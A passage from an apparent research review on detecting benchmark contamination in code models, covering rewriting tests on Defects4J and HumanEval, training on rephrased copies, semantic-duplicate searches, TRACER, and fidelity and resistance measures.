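A positive result doesn't show that the benchmark was in the training data. Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by its effect, as a score that is too high compared with other models' scores and doesn't carry over to similar questions. Picking the version of a model that scores best on the benchmark, which Matton and colleagues also count as contamination, could produce that effect.

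### Whether familiar code loses more

Another approach compares tasks within one model. If memory causes the drop, accuracy should fall most on the tasks most familiar to the model. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues tested this in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), using Defects4J, a collection of 854 bugs from Java projects. They renamed functions and variables with synonyms and rewrote loops and conditions without changing what the code did, then asked seven models to fix the bugs in both the original and the rewritten code. They measured familiarity by the log-likelihood of the original buggy file.

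All seven models did worse on the rewritten code, with drops from 4.0 points for GPT-4o to 16.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. But each model's average includes only bugs it fixed at least once in ten tries on the original code, which exaggerates the drop. A model with a 5% chance of fixing each bug on any try would fix about 40% of the bugs at least once in ten tries, and its average success rate on those would be about 12.5%. If it tried the same bugs again, unchanged, the rate would fall back to 5%, a drop of 7.5 points from chance alone. StarCoder2 fell from 13.9% to 6.1%, so selection could explain nearly all of its loss. The effect is much smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which started at 77.3%. Choosing the bugs with one set of runs and measuring the drop with another would avoid the problem.

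De Koning and colleagues could calculate log-likelihoods only for the four open models. In all four, the drop was largest for the most familiar fifth of the bugs. In three, the drop grew again for the least familiar code, probably because models are already less reliable there. The reported correlations cover only the more familiar half of the bugs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the drop always grew with familiarity.

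| Model | Correlation between familiarity and drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.047 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 | 0.049 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.40 | 0.080 |

The pattern is what memorisation would produce, but it is weak, and only Gemma's correlation remains significant after correcting for four tests. Differences in bug difficulty are a simpler explanation for some of it. Simple, conventional code has a high log-likelihood even if a model has never seen it, and bugs in such code are probably easier to fix. The success rate can fall much further on a bug that a model originally fixed in ten out of ten attempts than on one it fixed only once, and the largest drops were on the easiest bugs. Comparing bugs with the same starting success rate would show whether familiarity matters beyond difficulty.

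Another perturbation study reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Defects4J. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the prompts of eight open code models and measured how sharply the models' output moved away from the reference answer. Sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J and 0.5 to 0.8 on other program-repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models had learned general skills from the Defects4J data. The two studies' findings don't strictly conflict, because Djiré and colleagues used different models and scored text instead of test results. They also note that both memorisation and gaps in a model's knowledge can cause high sensitivity.

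### How new the newer bugs were

De Koning and colleagues also tested three commercial models on GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from January to October 2023. GPT-4o gained 1.8 points after the rewrite and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.3, while GPT-4o mini lost 8.7. None of the changes was statistically significant. If the models had never seen these bugs, the results would suggest that rewriting itself does little to lower scores, at least for the two larger models.

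The paper's introduction describes the bugs as later than the models' training data, but its results section gives training cutoffs of October 2023 for the two GPT models and about November 2023 for Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* and *GPT-4o mini* pages both give a knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023, so only bugs from the last month of the collection could be new to those models. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Claude trained on public internet data up to November 2024, more than a year after the newest bug.

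GitBug-Java is therefore not a set of unseen tasks for any of the three models. They may have seen fewer copies of these bugs than of the older ones in Defects4J, which could still explain a smaller drop. The samples are also tiny (37 bugs for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o mini), as is the SWE-rebench control's sample of 19 solved tasks.

The date of a bug is also a poor guide to the age of the code around it. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Mamede and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models predicted several collections of Java code. For Gemma 2 27B, the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more familiar code, was 0.38 on Defects4J, 0.56 on GitBug-Java and 0.90 on new projects. All nine models compared had lower values on GitBug-Java than on the new projects. This may be because GitBug-Java contains more conventional code, but a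 bug fixed in 2023 can also be in a file that had been public for years.

### Completing a truncated description

Developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders calculate the log-likelihood of a text, but a completion test, like the one Matton and colleagues ran with the "happy" string task, needs only ordinary access. The model doesn't solve anything, so the result is a useful signal that doesn't depend on the tests, hidden names or the difficulty of a rewrite.

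The missing part has to be something the model couldn't work out without having seen it before. In OpenAI's test with the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 also completed the issue's title with `ModelBackend.authenticate()`. A Django expert might guess that method from the rest of the title and the task's ID, so the completed title is weaker evidence of memorisation than the exact condition from the fix.

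In its wider search, OpenAI had GPT-5 question another model for up to 15 turns per task to extract details of the task. GPT-5 was given the description and the fix, so OpenAI had a separate model check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Using a fixed cut-off point in the text avoids that risk.

Completion tests also need a baseline for lucky or routine matches. Bisharat and colleagues showed Opus 4.8 the project, path and first 40% of each published TLA+ file and asked it to continue. For 46 of the 111 files, its continuation shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the real text. The same happened for 25 of the renamed copies, which existed only in the study. TLA+ files share a lot of standard text, and a model can reproduce it without remembering a particular file. For a benchmark description, a newly written task in the same style could provide a similar baseline.

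This signal lets a researcher check whether the tasks a model can complete are also the ones where it loses accuracy. For Opus they were not. It lost 8.7 points after renaming on the 46 tasks with a long match and 11.1 points on the other 65, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.70). But this is weak evidence against lost recall, because Bisharat and colleagues measured those losses with the name-based grade. Most of the loss came from hidden required names, which cause a correct specification to fail whether or not the model remembers the file.

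## Why an unchanged score does not clear a model

Most recent studies that only reworded a benchmark found that scores fell by a few points or not at all. A model that trained on the tasks can produce the same result in at least four ways.

A model that has memorised a task can recognise a reworded version by its meaning, so its score may not change. For example, one MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list. "Take a list that may contain other lists and return all the elements in one list" shares few words with the original, but a model that knows the task is unlikely to mistake it for another.

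The model may also have trained on a paraphrase of the task. HumanEval's `x_or_y` returns `x` if `n` is a prime number and `y` otherwise. Matton and colleagues found a near-copy in evol-instruct, a popular training dataset that language models helped to write. The task there is to write a C++ program to "decipher between two distinct possibilities". A model that learned the task from this copy does not depend on HumanEval's wording, so its score drops little when that wording changes.

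A rewrite can also keep the function's name and worked examples. The evol-instruct copy kept both, including the example in which `x_or_y(7, 34, 12)` returns 34, so a paraphrased task that keeps them still matches what the model learned.

Finally, both scores may be close to 100%. Suppose a model can solve 160 of HumanEval's 164 tasks without memorisation and has memorised solutions to the other four. Even if rewording made it fail all four, its score would fall only from 100% to 97.6%. Four losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.125 in a two-sided sign test, so the drop would not be significant.

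### Training on reworded copies

An early experiment showed how much a model can gain from reworded copies alone. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite the HumanEval tasks, changing the coding style, names and implementation but not what the programs did. They also translated the tasks into five other programming languages. They then trained two sizes of CodeLlama on these versions and tested the models on the original HumanEval.

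| Extra training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Original HumanEval tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Rephrased Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Translations into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translations into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |

After training on rephrased Python tasks, the 13B model outscored GPT-4, which Yang and colleagues list at 67.0%. A standard filter for shared ten-word sequences found every original task and none of the rephrased ones, partly because the rewriting procedure tried again whenever a detector caught a rewrite. The result shows that a copy can easily escape text matching, but it doesn't show how often accidental copies escape.

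A rewriting test works in the opposite direction, testing a model on rewordings when it may have trained on the originals. If a model can apply a solution learned from new wording to the old wording, it can probably do the reverse. Training on the originals raised the 13B model's score by 64.0 points, and training on rephrased Python raised it by 45.1, about 70% as much. For the 7B model, the share was about 52%. Some of this gain may come from ordinary practice at writing Python, and Yang and colleagues did not hold back any tasks to check. But if a test only reworded HumanEval again, the 13B model trained on rephrased Python would probably still score near 81%, about 45 points above its score before that training.

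This also happens outside code. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), two models that answer questions about images got inflated scores on the original questions after training on paraphrases of them. A rewrite that changed the meaning still revealed the contamination.

### Near-copies in real training data

Yang and colleagues also searched real datasets, using GPT-4 to judge whether the closest match to each HumanEval task was a rephrased copy. In samples of three large collections, they found copies of 8.5% of the tasks (RedPajama), 15.9% (StarCoder-Data) and 18.9% (The Stack). CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises generated by an OpenAI model, had copies of 12.8%. One of the matching CodeAlpaca exercises asks for the sum of all numbers from 1 to n, a task so common in programming courses that the match may be a coincidence.

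Benchmark tasks can enter training data indirectly through synthetic data like CodeAlpaca. A developer typically collects coding prompts, has an existing model answer them, and trains a new model on the answers, sometimes after checking them with tests. If the existing model has memorised HumanEval, or is prompted with HumanEval tasks as examples, it may write close variants of them. The developer can then train on those variants even after deleting every exact copy of the benchmark.

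Matton and colleagues at Cohere added evol-instruct, a synthetic dataset, to the training of a Command R model. The HumanEval score rose by 9% and the MBPP score by 2%, while the score on LBPP, a set of 161 newly written Python problems, did not change. Leakage would explain this pattern, but Matton and colleagues also point out that there are only so many short, self-contained exercises, and a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them without copying anything. LBPP is also harder, because its writers aimed for problems that a strong model could not solve, so extra practice on easy exercises might not have raised that score.

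*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports a much larger search. It covers about 260 GB of the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, including 1% of the text from the first and largest stage of training and all the data from later stages. In this study, a training example counts as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the benchmark task. This definition is broader than a close copy because it includes examples that ask for something more general.

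By that definition, every MBPP task and 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, had at least one duplicate. For each task, software picked 100 likely matches from each of five datasets, and a Gemini model judged them. With 500 candidates per task, a judge that wrongly accepted 1% would produce about five false duplicates, so a task could meet the definition through the judge's errors alone. The MBPP result is still convincing, because about 40% of the closest matches were judged duplicates and the judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of pairs in a check against human labels. CodeForces problems had only a few duplicates each on average, so the 76% depends much more on the second Gemini model that rechecked the flagged pairs. But the search covered so little of the early training data that it must have missed some duplicates.

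Ordinary filters would have removed few of these duplicates. The methods the study tried, including those described for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Olmo 3 itself, together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

### Sorting the overlap with TRACER

A near-copy and a loosely related exercise probably don't help a model equally. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) therefore sorts pairs of tasks into four categories. The last column gives the number of pairs in its hand-labelled test set.

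| Category | Benchmark task | Training task | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | Return the largest integer in a list | Find the largest number in an array | 29 |
| Nearly identical | Return the largest integer in a list | Return the largest value and its index | 108 |
| Shared logic | Return the longest string, breaking ties alphabetically | Print the longest string | 128 |
| Unrelated | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path in a graph | 275 |

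TRACER first has a language model rewrite all the descriptions in one format, which removes differences in style. It then scores how similar each pair is in meaning. Pairs scoring 0.6 or below count as unrelated, and those scoring 0.9 or above count as identical. A language model classifies the rest. Finally, TRACER discards trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, because they are so common.

With GPT-5 as the classifier, TRACER found 91% of the overlapping pairs, and 93% of the pairs it flagged did overlap. Yang and colleagues' detector, also running on GPT-5, found only 17% of the overlapping pairs, though every pair it flagged did overlap. Much of that gap arises because their detector looks for rephrased versions of the same task, while nearly half of the 265 overlapping pairs share only their logic. A detector that found every identical and nearly identical pair and nothing else would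 find just 52% of the overlapping pairs.

The categories are also hard to separate, and the shared-logic example in the table could easily be classed as a near-copy. Di and colleagues did not measure how much each kind of overlap raises a model's score. Their method needs the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

### Gains on tasks the model never saw

The soft-contamination study measured the effect on scores by splitting each benchmark in half, training Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half, and testing it on the original tasks from both halves. For the reworded MBPP copies, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new descriptions and solutions.

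| Training data | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar tasks that are not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. After training on exact copies, the model scored 14.2 points higher on the seen half than on the unseen half. Memorisation should produce a gap like this, and a rewriting test might detect it. After training on reworded copies, the gap was only 1.5 points, because the unseen half had improved nearly as much.

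A model can't recall a task it never trained on, so the gain on the unseen half came from something more general. The model may have learned what MBPP tasks usually expect or become better at Python. The jump of nearly 12 points on HumanEval suggests it became better at Python. Claude's new solutions had a comment above each line explaining the code, so they may have been good teaching material.

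The results varied between benchmarks. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries to solve, training on either exact or reworded copies raised accuracy by about 20 points, equally on seen and unseen stories. The study calls such a gain shallow generalization if it does not extend to related benchmarks. Scores on a second detective benchmark stayed flat, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing there, so the flat scores are weak evidence that the skill was narrow. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, reworded copies barely helped, and one version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both seen and unseen puzzles.

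The study also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. It estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task, and used that rate for each of 125 MuSR stories, half the total. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen stories than versions trained without the duplicates. The rate may be realistic for a single story, but because 125 stories had duplicates at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set, more than most developers would include by accident.

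These results make it harder to separate recall from learning. If a model has learned patterns typical of a benchmark, paraphrasing a task won't remove its advantage, because the reworded task still belongs to that benchmark. An unchanged score would then correctly suggest that the model isn't reciting solutions, but it could still overstate how well the model handles other programming work.

### Twenty rewriting strategies

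In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewriting a benchmark removes the benefit of contamination. They chose ten open models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, that showed no sign of knowing the benchmarks under three detection methods. They then trained each model on the benchmarks and compared it with its clean version. GPT-4o rewrote the questions using 20 strategies, from adding typos to writing new questions on the same subject.

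The two measures compare results question by question. Let R(M, D) be the list of which questions a clean model M gets right and wrong on the original benchmark D. M′ is the same model after contamination, D′ is the rewritten benchmark, and H is the share of questions on which two such lists differ.

fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))

resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M′, D′))

A rewrite has high fidelity if it does not change the clean model's results. It has high resistance if training on the original questions does not change a model's results on the rewritten ones. Here is an invented example with five questions.

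| Model and version | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |
| Clean, rewritten | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |
| Contaminated, original | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | 100% |
| Contaminated, rewritten | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | 100% |

The clean model's results change on Q2 and Q3, so fidelity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, although its score stays at 40%. On the rewritten version, the clean and contaminated models differ on Q2, Q4 and Q5, so resistance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Someone testing a commercial model would have only the last two rows and would see no drop, even though contamination had added 60 points to both scores.

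Of the 20 strategies, 16 keep the meaning of the question. None of these 16 raised resistance significantly on all five benchmarks, compared with leaving the questions unchanged. The table shows some of the averages after Sun and colleagues' milder contamination, which mixed the benchmark with 20,000 other examples. GSM8K contains school word problems, and RepliQA asks about invented people and places.

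| Rewrite | GSM8K fidelity | GSM8K resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.748 | 1.000 | 0.709 |
| Into Chinese and back | 0.985 | 0.747 | 0.995 | 0.710 |
| Synonyms | 0.864 | 0.748 | 0.964 | 0.773 |
| Several rewordings combined | 0.811 | 0.768 | 0.963 | 0.801 |
| Into Chinese | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.962 | 0.966 |

On GSM8K, no rewrite in the table changed resistance by more than 0.02. On RepliQA, translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966, apparently because the models could no longer retrieve the invented facts. Fidelity on RepliQA is not very informative, because a clean model gets almost every question wrong however it is worded.

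The other four strategies involve writing new questions, and Sun and colleagues could use them on only two benchmarks. These strategies raised resistance significantly on both, to between 0.91 and 0.98, but fidelity fell to between 0.66 and 0.77. In one case, a question about the products of a chemical reaction became a much harder one about how that reaction compares with others of its type. Some of the new answer keys were also wrong.

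Resistance is a flawed measure of memorisation because it counts every changed result, including those that extra training can cause by making a model forget. After mild contamination, Falcon3-10B gained only 0.8 points on GSM8K but failed about 11% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Such changes lower resistance however good the rewrite is. A third version of each model, trained on the other examples without the benchmark, would show how high resistance could realistically go. Without that version, comparing resistance on rewritten and unchanged questions is more trustworthy than relying on the absolute values.

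### How far this applies to code

None of the five benchmarks Sun and colleagues used contains code tasks. Three are multiple-choice tests, where a contaminated model only has to favour the right option. A code model has to reproduce or rebuild a whole program, so a small lapse in recall can make it fail. Code also allows rewrites that have no close equivalent in their study, such as renaming every identifier in a project.

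But light rewording fails to expose memorisation on GSM8K because the new text still identifies the same problem with the same answer, and this should be equally true of code. The available code experiments are consistent with this. Yang and colleagues' models carried solutions across different wordings, and in Bisharat and colleagues' experiment, Qwen kept more than half of its gain from training on TLA+ tasks after the renaming. The finding about light rewording therefore probably applies to code, although the numbers don't. The GSM8K study leaves the question open for deeper rewrites.

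There is some evidence that deeper rewrites do work on code. *DyCodeEval* reports that models deliberately trained on HumanEval or MBPP no longer had inflated scores when the same algorithms appeared in new settings. One original task is to split a string into words at commas or spaces. In the new version, the developer of a recommendation system must extract the words from a user's post. The new description is more than twice as long, so part of any drop could come from added difficulty. Guan and colleagues found that training a model on the original CRUXEval programs moderately affected its results on the altered ones, but they judged the altered programs still useful for evaluating it.

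A rewrite can still be useful even though it can't show that a model hasn't memorised the benchmark. It can bring an inflated score closer to the model's real ability, and it can expose verbatim recall, as when Codex returned the old program after the objective had changed. A drop well beyond what rewriting alone would cause is evidence that the model relied on something in the original description.
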